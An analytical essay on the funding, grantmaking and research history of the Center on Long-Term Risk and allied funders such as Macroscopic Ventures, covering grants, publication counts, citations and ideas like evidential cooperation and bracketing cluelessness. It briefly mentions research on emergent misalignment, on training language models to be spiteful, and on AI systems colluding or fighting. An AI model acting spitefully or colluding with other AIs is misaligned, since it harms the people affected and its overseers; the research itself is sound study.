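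More recent grants follow CLR's agenda closely but are small. Nathaniel Sauerberg got $15,277 in 2023 to free him from teaching while he worked on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), and another researcher got £2,000 in 2024 to study cheating in SPI schemes. The only grant for emergent misalignment, in October 2025, was $1,300. CLR's own staff do most of its work on these two subjects, and the fund can't pay them, so the grants greatly understate how much CLR cares about both.

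### Paying for people

About 691,000 dollars, or 42 per cent of the fund's money, went to scholarships and other support for degree students. In 2021 the managers paid for Timothy Chan to spend four months in Beijing alongside people working on global priorities, and the next year they gave him 85,144 dollars for a master's degree in computer science. In 2024 he got 9,000 pounds for a joint project testing how punitive language models are.

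Spending so much on one person makes more sense if suitable people are scarce. CLR reported individual contact with over 150 people in 2022, and guessed that perhaps five to ten of them might become really valuable to the community. It also said its caution in communicating about s-risks limited its outreach.

Much of the fund's money went to people CLR already knew. At least 29 per cent went to seven people who had worked at FRI or CLR, or later did. Johannes Treutlein, a former staff member, got 144,579 dollars for a master's degree, the second-largest sum on the list. Two of the three managers had worked with him. They said that they had considered the conflict of interest carefully, and that grants within their network were particularly cost-effective because they already knew the applicants. This is a fair argument for a small fund with little time to investigate strangers. But a manager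 who has worked with an applicant probably shares many of that applicant's assumptions, so outside applicants have to prove things that insiders don't.

The fund's managers came from the circle that had developed the case for s-risks, so forum writers controlled the fund and didn't need to persuade an outside foundation. Tomasik helped decide 19 of the first 20 grants, at various times with Lukas Gloor, Jonas Vollmer and Stefan Torges. Tobias Baumann has been a manager for every grant since the start of 2022. Ruairi Donnelly, probably the Felicifia user Ruairi, chaired CLR's board in 2022.

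Several recipients became better known for other work. Daniel Kokotajlo received $27,450 in November 2018 so that he could study acausal interactions between AI systems instead of teaching during his PhD. He later worked at CLR and left for OpenAI in early 2022. In 2023 he was one of six evaluators for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) names only three of the six, including Kokotajlo and Olle Häggström, who had been an adviser to FRI. Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group for which SFF recommended $1,305,000 in 2026.

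Jaime Sevilla got $12,147 in 2019 to study when actions are time-sensitive. The fund's managers thought he was unlikely to make s-risks his main focus, and they were right. He co-founded Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. SFF recommended $646,000 for Epoch in 2026. Both groups did better in that round than CLR. The fund may have helped Kokotajlo and Sevilla at a useful moment, but both were already doing promising research, and nobody knows what they would have done without the money.

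A team with a project called Modeling Cooperation asked for $75,000 in 2019 to extend a mathematical model of races to build powerful technologies. One reviewer was tentatively negative, and another doubted that the team's methods would work for AI races. The managers gave the team $20,000 and encouraged it to consider other research. SFF has since supported a project with the same name, including with $108,000 in 2026.

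The fund has shrunk a lot. The average grant was about $48,000 through 2022 and $15,000 after that. Only three of the grants listed are from 2025 or later, and they total less than $8,000. CLR's shortfall in 2023 may have led donors to give to CLR itself instead, or larger funders may have begun supporting the same people. The list doesn't show why the fund shrank, because CLR gave detailed reasons for all 20 grants made by the end of 2021 but for none of the 26 since.

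### Macroscopic Ventures

The largest funder with roots in the s-risk community is Macroscopic Ventures. It was founded in Switzerland in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research and renamed Polaris Ventures in July 2022. The EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*, an early public description, describes its aim as improving the lives of future generations and lists AI, decision theory, game theory, population ethics and the study of peace and conflict among its subjects. CLR worked on most of the same subjects.

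Macroscopic very likely had a close relationship with EAF. Both were Swiss, and Macroscopic has funded CLR, which was EAF's main project when Macroscopic appeared. A CLR annual review that Torges wrote in December 2020 is also an early record of Macroscopic's wealth. None of this shows who provided the original money or whether EAF's leaders set Macroscopic up.

Its wealth has changed quickly. Successive versions of an EA Forum entry put its equity at around 45 million dollars in late 2020, 350 million in May 2021 and 550 million in September 2021, mostly in assets that were hard to sell. By July 2022 its assets were around 200 million. Swings this large make it hard for a grantmaker to promise steady support.

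It made its two biggest known commitments while that fortune was growing. In May 2021 it pledged $15 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on how AI systems can cooperate with people and one another. That is about nine times the CLR Fund's total giving. In September it pledged $3 million to Carnegie Mellon University for a laboratory led by Vincent Conitzer, who had developed SPIs with Caspar Oesterheld. The CLR Fund had started supporting Oesterheld's graduate studies the month before, expecting him to move to the new laboratory. He received $100,000 in all.

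CLR published its agenda on conflict and cooperation in March 2020, 14 months before the larger pledge. The agenda and the pledge cover the same subject and involve some of the same people, so the agenda probably influenced the pledge. But the grantmaker has not listed it among its reasons in any public document, and the other agendas on cooperative AI from that year could have led a donor to make the same gift on their own.

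Some of the money has returned to CLR through the Cooperative AI Foundation, which helped pay for CLR's experiments on whether training can make language models spiteful. The foundation also attracts donors with no connection to s-risks. In *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, Hammond (2026) announced a joint call with a science philanthropy, an AI company and a British government research agency.

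### The Anthropic shares and the plans for growth

In 2021 and 2022 the grantmaker also bought shares in Anthropic, now one of the leading AI companies. The EA Forum lists it among the investors in Anthropic's first two funding rounds, which raised $124 million and $580 million. Tallinn led the first round, and Moskovitz took part in it. All three are known backers of CLR, so if they still hold large stakes, a fall in Anthropic's share price could reduce several of CLR's sources of income at once.

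The size of Macroscopic's original stake is not public, nor is how much of it remains. Even a very small stake could matter, since 0.01 per cent of a company worth a trillion dollars would be worth 100 million dollars. The investment also gives Macroscopic a financial interest in an industry that its grantees study and sometimes want governments to restrain.

The grantmaker Macroscopic gave away around 30 million dollars in 2025 and plans to expand, according to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*. Its job advertisement *Operations Manager Finance and Compliance*, which had appeared by April 2026, describes a team of 14 that is deploying up to 100 million dollars "this year in grants and investments" and expects to deploy significantly more in later years. The two sums aren't directly comparable, because the larger one is a maximum and includes investments that might earn the money back.

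The advertisement lists three areas: AI (including governance, policy, welfare and cooperation), "societal long-term risks" (by which Macroscopic means fanatical ideologies and malevolent actors), and animal welfare. Macroscopic says in its profile on the recruitment site Idealist, *Macroscopic Ventures*, that it wants to help build a future guided by "reason and compassion". Neither text mentions suffering risks. Macroscopic's past grantees include CLR, the Institute for Law and AI, and a New York University programme on the minds and moral status of animals and AI systems.

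### A small share of a growing field

In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from May 2026, a staff member at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) expects the organization to move about $1 billion in AI grants that year from Good Ventures, its main funding partner. Grants from other donors it advises would add to this.

| Money | Amount in dollars | Compared with 1 billion |
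|---|---|---|
| CLR's fundraising target for 2026 | 400,000 | 0.04% |
| SFF's recommendations for CLR in 2026 | 362,000 | 0.04% |
| Macroscopic's grants in 2025 | 30 million | 3% |
| Macroscopic's planned grants and investments | up to 100 million | up to 10% |

Macroscopic also funds animal welfare, so these percentages overstate its share of AI philanthropy, but it is still a substantial funder. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that about 29 million dollars of SFF's recommendations that year were for AI, almost the same as Macroscopic's grants for all its causes.

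CLR's small share doesn't necessarily mean that the big donors considered s-risks and rejected them. The recruitment post says large sums remain unspent because too few people can investigate grants. A commenter doubted this and named five well-known AI safety groups that he thought could each use another $10 million. The author replied that a good group may still have a funding gap because it wants a wider range of donors, because its next project falls below the funder's standard, or because nobody has had time to look at it again. Any of these could apply to CLR. But a group asking for $400,000 in a field with this much money is presumably not a high priority for most of the people who control that money.

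### Named for s-risks, or chosen because of them?

Money given for s-risks by name is easier to count. Open Philanthropy's grant to EAF, the CLR Fund's 46 grants and SFF's recommendations for CLR in 2025 and 2026 come to about 3.2 million dollars. The total excludes individual donations to CLR and the Center for Reducing Suffering, and Macroscopic's support for CLR, for which no sum is public. It also includes some money only weakly connected to s-risks. Open Philanthropy wanted EAF to emphasize goals it shared with others, and the CLR Fund paid 50,083 dollars in 2020 for Sotala's work on models of the mind, which the fund's managers called "only indirectly relevant" to s-risks.

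Far more money went to causes that s-risk arguments may have helped to select. Macroscopic's two 2021 pledges and its 2025 grants total about $48 million, 15 times the sum given explicitly for s-risk work. Some of this money may be counted twice, since the 2025 grants could include instalments of the 2021 pledges or money for CLR. Grants from 2022 to 2024 are missing from the total.

How much of the 48 million to credit to s-risk arguments depends on what the donors would have funded otherwise. Someone worried only about extinction might also pay for research on AI governance or on keeping tyrants away from advanced AI. Animal welfare was a major cause in effective altruism long before most of the movement's members had heard of s-risks. Funding for the welfare of AI systems is harder to explain by a fear of extinction, though an interest in consciousness or animal ethics could also motivate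 it.

The combination of grants is stronger evidence than any single grant, because conflict between AI systems, malevolent or fanatical rulers, and sentient machines are three of the main routes to astronomical suffering that people around FRI and CLR had described, and few funders outside that circle support all three. The EA Forum's entry on Macroscopic also lists the 2020 post on malevolent actors by Althaus and Baumann as further reading, although the forum's editors may have chosen it themselves. Donors from this circle would probably have given to AI safety or to animals anyway, so the arguments more likely redirected donations than increased them. Without the arguments, the Cooperative AI Foundation would probably have started with much less than 15 million dollars, and might have had less to offer when Google DeepMind and the other partners were looking for a way to fund research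 on cooperation.

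## What do publication and citation records show was kept or dropped?

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) lists 140 research outputs on its website, dated from 2009 to 2026. Tomasik wrote the first two, on wild animals and space settlement, before the organization existed. Most entries have subject labels, and the table shows the number of entries for each subject by period. Multi-agent systems and safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) share a row because many entries have both labels.

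| Subject | 2009–14 | 2015–18 | 2019–22 | 2023–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 8 | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| Prioritization and general strategy | 10 | 12 | 7 | 3 |
| Decision theory | 0 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| AI forecasting | 1 | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| Multi-agent systems and SPIs | 0 | 4 | 15 | 11 |
| Model personas | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Other or no label | 1 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 46 | 39 | 35 |

Ethics and prioritization make up 70 per cent of the entries up to 2018 and 15 per cent of those since. The share covering multi-agent work, safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) and personas rose from 6 to 55 per cent between the same periods.

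Ethics entries fell from five in 2017 to two in 2018. Only one came later, the first in a 2020 series in which Gloor argued against moral realism. The last essays defending a suffering-focused view, including *Tranquilism*, are from 2017. The writing guidelines and Open Philanthropy's grant both date from 2019, so they can't have started the decline, though they may have helped make it permanent.

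According to a 2016 report on its "path to impact", FRI also planned not to continue its research indefinitely and would eventually have to concentrate on an intervention. If all went well, it would spend less time on general questions about ethics and priorities.

Forecasting probably disappeared because one person left a small organization, rather than because its priorities changed. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote or co-wrote at least four of the seven forecasting entries from 2019 to 2022, and the catalogue has none after 2022, the year he left for OpenAI.

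### How far to trust the count

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) assigned the current labels long after it published much of the work. An older CLR page, *Future Suffering & Macrostrategy*, used that heading for essays that the catalogue now files under "Prioritization & macrostrategy". A publication list that CLR compiled no earlier than November 2022 had no heading for SPIs or personas. Baumann's 2018 post on the obstacles to surrogate goals now carries the SPI label, although Oesterheld and Conitzer did not publish their paper on SPIs until 2021.

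Some labels also make it hard to tell what a work is about. *Bracketing Cluelessness*, the 2025 paper that favours helping in the near term, is labelled decision theory, though it is among the most important entries for setting priorities. A 2023 post on making AIs less spiteful is labelled multi-agent work, but its subject is now part of the persona agenda.

Entries differ greatly in size. The *Nature* paper on emergent misalignment and a self-described "half-baked and unpolished" 2018 post, originally meant for internal discussion, each count as one output. Five of the 16 ethics entries for 2015–18 appeared in 2015, and most of those five belong to a single list of open questions.

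The fall in work on prioritization is the hardest to interpret, because CLR keeps much of its strategic research private. It may have published less on the subject without doing less research on it. The catalogue also leaves out work by other organizations. The Center for Reducing Suffering still publishes on suffering-focused ethics, so that subject partly moved there.

### Two arguments that lasted

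A 2016 essay in the catalogue argued that AI failures could differ enormously in how much suffering they cause, and that averting the worst seemed especially promising because most AI safety researchers were aiming for a highly specific best case. In 2023 Nicolas Macé, Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton began their post on spite by asking which kinds of misalignment would be particularly bad, and how far people could prevent them even if they failed to make AI do what its overseers intend. The persona agenda is an attempt to answer that question for language models.

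Tomasik's case for compromise also lasted, but his practical proposals did not. The catalogue's essays from 2013 and 2014 suggest promoting democracy, tolerance and international cooperation, and one tries to estimate how much suffering each dollar spent promoting cooperation might prevent. Later entries are about bargaining between machines. The aim is still to find deals that all sides prefer to fighting, but the people who would have to act are now AI developers rather than voters or governments.

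### Who cites the work?

The group's main academic statement of its case is Sotala and Gloor's journal article *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017). They argued that s-risks are comparable to extinction in severity and probability, and that many value systems give reasons to prevent them. They also suggested that there might be AI safeguards that help specifically against s-risks.

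By November 2025, Sotala and Gloor's article had 13 citations and 723 downloads on PhilArchive, an archive of philosophy papers. A 2019 paper on the long-term trajectories of civilization, which Sotala wrote with 13 other people, had 12 citations there, and a 2022 paper on digital suffering by the philosophers Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley had six. Thirteen citations is therefore a respectable number for philosophy in this area, but a small one for an article meant to change a field's priorities.

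These counts miss many technical papers and nearly all forum posts. Rankless' *Kaj Sotala*, which uses a broader database, lists a combined 161 citations for nine of Sotala's papers, with no separate figure for the s-risk article. It also leaves out citations from papers that have never been cited themselves. The article also reached people in AI safety through the Future of Life Institute's podcast, which devoted a whole episode to it in June 2018, *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala*.

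PhilArchive's total does not separate citations by colleagues from citations by strangers, so the share of self-citation is unknown. Among the academics who took up the term, Phil Torres, who published a paper on space colonization and suffering risks in 2018, was one of Sotala's co-authors on the trajectories paper. Steven Umbrello and Stefan Lorenz Sorgner, who wrote about suffering risks and embodied AI in 2019, seem to have had no such connection.

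Philosophers can also discuss suffering on this scale without citing FRI. *Sims and Vulnerability*, a paper on the ethics of copying human minds into computers, considers the danger that researchers will create suffering "potentially of an unprecedented magnitude" and be unable to detect it. It cites Thomas Metzinger, Sander Beckers and John Basl on this danger. Their proposals range from Metzinger's ban on research into artificial consciousness to Basl's more modest precautions.

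Writers cite the 2016 article by Althaus and Gloor for two different definitions of s-risks. In a 2023 guide, DiGiovanni quotes the article's definition as suffering in "cosmically significant amounts" and dates that wording to 2016, but the organization only adopted it after December 2019. Other writers cite the article for the older definition, which makes a comparison with past suffering.

Tobias Baumann's 2022 book *Avoiding the Worst* is the longest introduction to suffering risks. It is not in CLR's catalogue, perhaps because he had by then co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering. A 2025 general survey of AI risks cites a 2017 piece of his instead of the book, though the book would be the natural citation for a newcomer.

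### What mainstream AI safety took up

That survey, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), covers s-risks in a note marked optional. It follows another optional note on "ikigai risks", the danger that people will be safe and prosperous but lose their sense of purpose because machines do everything better. For s-risks, the survey cites Althaus and Gloor, Baumann, and DiGiovanni, all of whom have worked at FRI or CLR. Its examples include sentient programs that people create carelessly and trillions of artificial minds forced to work in terrible conditions. These examples are closer to the suffering subroutines that Tomasik described on Felicifia in 2011 than to CLR's later work on threats.

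Other major documents cover the subject less. The International AI Safety Report, a government-commissioned summary of the evidence, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The leading AI companies' safety policies set thresholds mainly for abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack or automate AI research. Astronomical suffering is not one of these categories, and adding it would be hard because no test of a current model could show that the model had crossed the threshold. 80,000 Hours has had a short profile of s-risks since 2022 but covers malevolent actors and AI welfare more, and readers can care about those topics without accepting forecasts of astronomical suffering.

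Research on conflict between AIs has spread further than the term "s-risks". In *CLR's Annual Report 2021* (2021), the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) asked whether it was becoming a group with an "outsized impact" on research relevant to s-risks. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Hammond and a large group of colleagues identified three ways in which systems of many AIs can fail: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The report lists seven underlying causes, including information asymmetries and commitment problems, both of which CLR had been studying since its 2020 agenda. It presents them as general problems for the safety and governance of advanced AI.

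CLR deserves only part of the credit for this. Scholars of war had explained conflict by private information and unreliable promises decades earlier, and CLR's agenda drew on their work. Hammond's publisher, the Cooperative AI Foundation, was not a disinterested outsider, since Macroscopic Ventures backed it.

Essays from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, come closer to the original concern. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that threats could cancel the gains from moral bargaining, which FRI's researchers would have recognized as a problem. But Moorhouse and MacAskill treat it as one obstacle to a very good future rather than the main thing to prevent.

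### Judged imprudent

Doubt about the value of human survival was prominent in the early essays. The catalogue still includes Tomasik's argument that space settlement would probably increase suffering. It also includes his 2013 piece *Against Wishful Thinking*, in which he called it unjustified to expect humanity's future to reduce more suffering than it creates. He thought such optimism could do harm. Gloor's 2018 essay on downside-focused values made the weaker claim that people with those values had better priorities than preventing extinction. No later entry seems to be mainly about whether survival is good.

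The 2019 writing guidelines discouraged such pessimism, mainly to avoid inciting violence and to improve relations with people who work to prevent extinction. People at the organization had come to think it was unwise to make the argument publicly, whether or not it was correct. Some writers on the EA Forum have continued to question whether reducing extinction risk is good on balance, while arguing strongly against trying to increase it.

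CLR can do most of its present work without settling whether humanity's survival is good. Preventing a war between AIs, for example, is worthwhile either way.

Moral advocacy followed a similar course, but there was also an argument against it on the merits. In 2009 Tomasik thought that spreading concern for wild animals was more effective than trying to re-engineer ecosystems. By 2017 FRI was less sure and published an essay weighing the arguments for and against spreading values, including how it compared with influencing new technology directly. A 2016 essay had already given one reason to prefer technology. It argued that smarter-than-human AI should be better than people at preserving its goals, so anyone who wants to influence the very distant future should focus on how AI turns out. A change in an AI's goals might outlast a change in public opinion, which may fade before it matters.

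There were also reasons for caution, since the Effective Altruism Foundation had cut back its public advocacy after people with other priorities objected. Nobody showed that advocacy doesn't work. In a sense CLR has gone back to spreading values with its research on personas, which is meant to make language models less cruel, though almost nobody would oppose that change.

### Left behind without an argument

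Wild animals in space seem to have been dropped as a topic. The catalogue's last entry on animals is a 2017 paper that isn't about other planets. In it, Simon Knutsson and the philosopher Christian Munthe argued that a decent person should be cautious about how she treats fish, snails and insects, since they might be sentient.

CLR doesn't seem to have published a reason for leaving the subject, but Tomasik's argument about energy may explain it. Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. A civilization that used 1 per cent of a star's output for computing would have roughly 20 million times as much energy as an Earth-like planet receives. Even if wildlife produced a million times as much suffering per unit of energy as computers did, the computers could still contain about 20 times as much suffering as the planet. On these assumptions, someone worried about the far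 future should worry mostly about digital minds. Wild animals would be a smaller part of the problem, though this doesn't show that Tomasik was wrong to include them.

### Cooperation with distant civilizations

In 2017, Caspar Oesterheld extended the idea of compromise to agents who never communicate. Under evidential decision theory, a person treats her own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose, which gives her a reason to cooperate with them. Oesterheld combined this with the view that the universe is very large and probably contains many agents who reason alike but want different things. If someone here who wants to reduce suffering also helps advance other values, she has reason to expect that distant agents with those values are helping advance hers. CLR now calls the idea evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

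*The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021), by William MacAskill, Oesterheld, Carl Shulman and two colleagues, defends the idea. It argues that an altruist should often act on evidential decision theory even if she thinks causal decision theory is much more likely to be true. Suppose causal theory favours one option by 10 lives, while evidential theory favours the other by one life for each of a million agents who decide as she does. If she gives evidential theory a 1 per cent credence, the second option has an expected advantage of 10,000 lives, against 9.9 for the first. Like any comparison between theories, this depends on measuring both in the same unit.

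In 2023 Johannes Treutlein modelled ECL as a bargaining problem and found that, in simple examples, the gains from cooperation fall as each agent becomes less confident that the other exists. The following year the Center on Long-Term Risk published a post with a more damaging objection, that an agent's choices are plausibly much more closely correlated with those of agents who share her values than with those of agents who don't.

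Suppose the universe contains equal numbers of suffering reducers and beauty lovers. Each can pursue their own aim, which is worth 1 to their own side and nothing to the other, or act on a compromise worth 0.6 to each side. When a suffering reducer compromises, she gets evidence that others in both groups are compromising too. By her values, each suffering reducer who compromises produces 0.6 instead of 1, and each beauty lover who compromises produces 0.6 instead of 0. If her choice makes both groups equally more likely to compromise, she gains. But suppose it raises the probability by 90 percentage points among suffering reducers and by only 30 among beauty lovers. Her side then loses 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 for each suffering reducer and gains 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for each beauty lover, so she would do better to pursue her own aim.

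Of the demoted ideas, this one comes closest to having been refuted from inside the group, though the post gave a reason for scepticism rather than a proof. It applied the doubt mainly to humans and early AIs, adding that it probably holds for advanced superintelligences too. CLR's remaining interest is partly defensive, since it has also published advice on avoiding serious mistakes in dealings of this kind.

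### Setting the far future aside

*Bracketing Cluelessness* develops two ways of setting aside effects that are too unclear to judge. The paper could undermine the whole case for putting s-risks first, not just one of these ideas.

Suppose a policy's effect on three people's welfare depends on which of two possibilities is true, and there is no basis for assigning a probability to either.

| | First possibility | Second possibility |
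|---|---|---|
| Ann | +10 | −9 |
| Ben | −9 | +10 |
| Cem | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The first method, bottom-up bracketing, is applied to one person at a time. Nobody can tell whether the policy is good for Ann, and the same is true for Ben, so the method leaves both out. That leaves Cem, who loses, so the policy fails. But the policy does more good than harm whichever possibility is true. The paper acknowledges that bottom-up bracketing can give this kind of result. Top-down bracketing avoids it by using the largest groups whose combined welfare clearly goes up or down. Here that group is all three people, so the policy passes.

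Both methods can also rank one option above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first. Someone with preferences like that might accept a series of trades that leaves her worse off. The paper argues that a natural extension of bracketing to choices made over time avoids this.

Bracketing favours near-term charity because a donor can rarely tell what would help anyone in the distant future. Writers for the Center on Long-Term Risk had doubted the focus on the far future before. In an essay the center published in 2016, Tomasik pointed out that we may be living in one of many short-lived simulations run by an advanced civilization. If a donor has a million simulated copies, they all help someone by giving to a charity that works today, but only the donor in the original world can influence a far future. In 2024 Clifton and DiGiovanni, who later co-wrote *Bracketing Cluelessness*,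 also rejected the idea that people could dismiss cluelessness simply because other ways of making decisions "win" more often.

Neither DiGiovanni nor the Center on Long-Term Risk has treated the bracketing paper as a reason to stop. DiGiovanni published his agenda on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) the following year. The Center calls SPIs "unusually robust", and in 2025 it wrote that it wanted interventions that look good even after allowing for deep uncertainty about the long-term future. If it finds one, there will be no unclear effect to set aside. But an SPI only guarantees that the parties to a bargain are no worse off. Suppose two AIs avoid a war and divide a galaxy, and neither cares about the minds it runs there. Those minds are not parties to the deal, and whether peace is better for them is the kind of question the paper says people may be clueless about.
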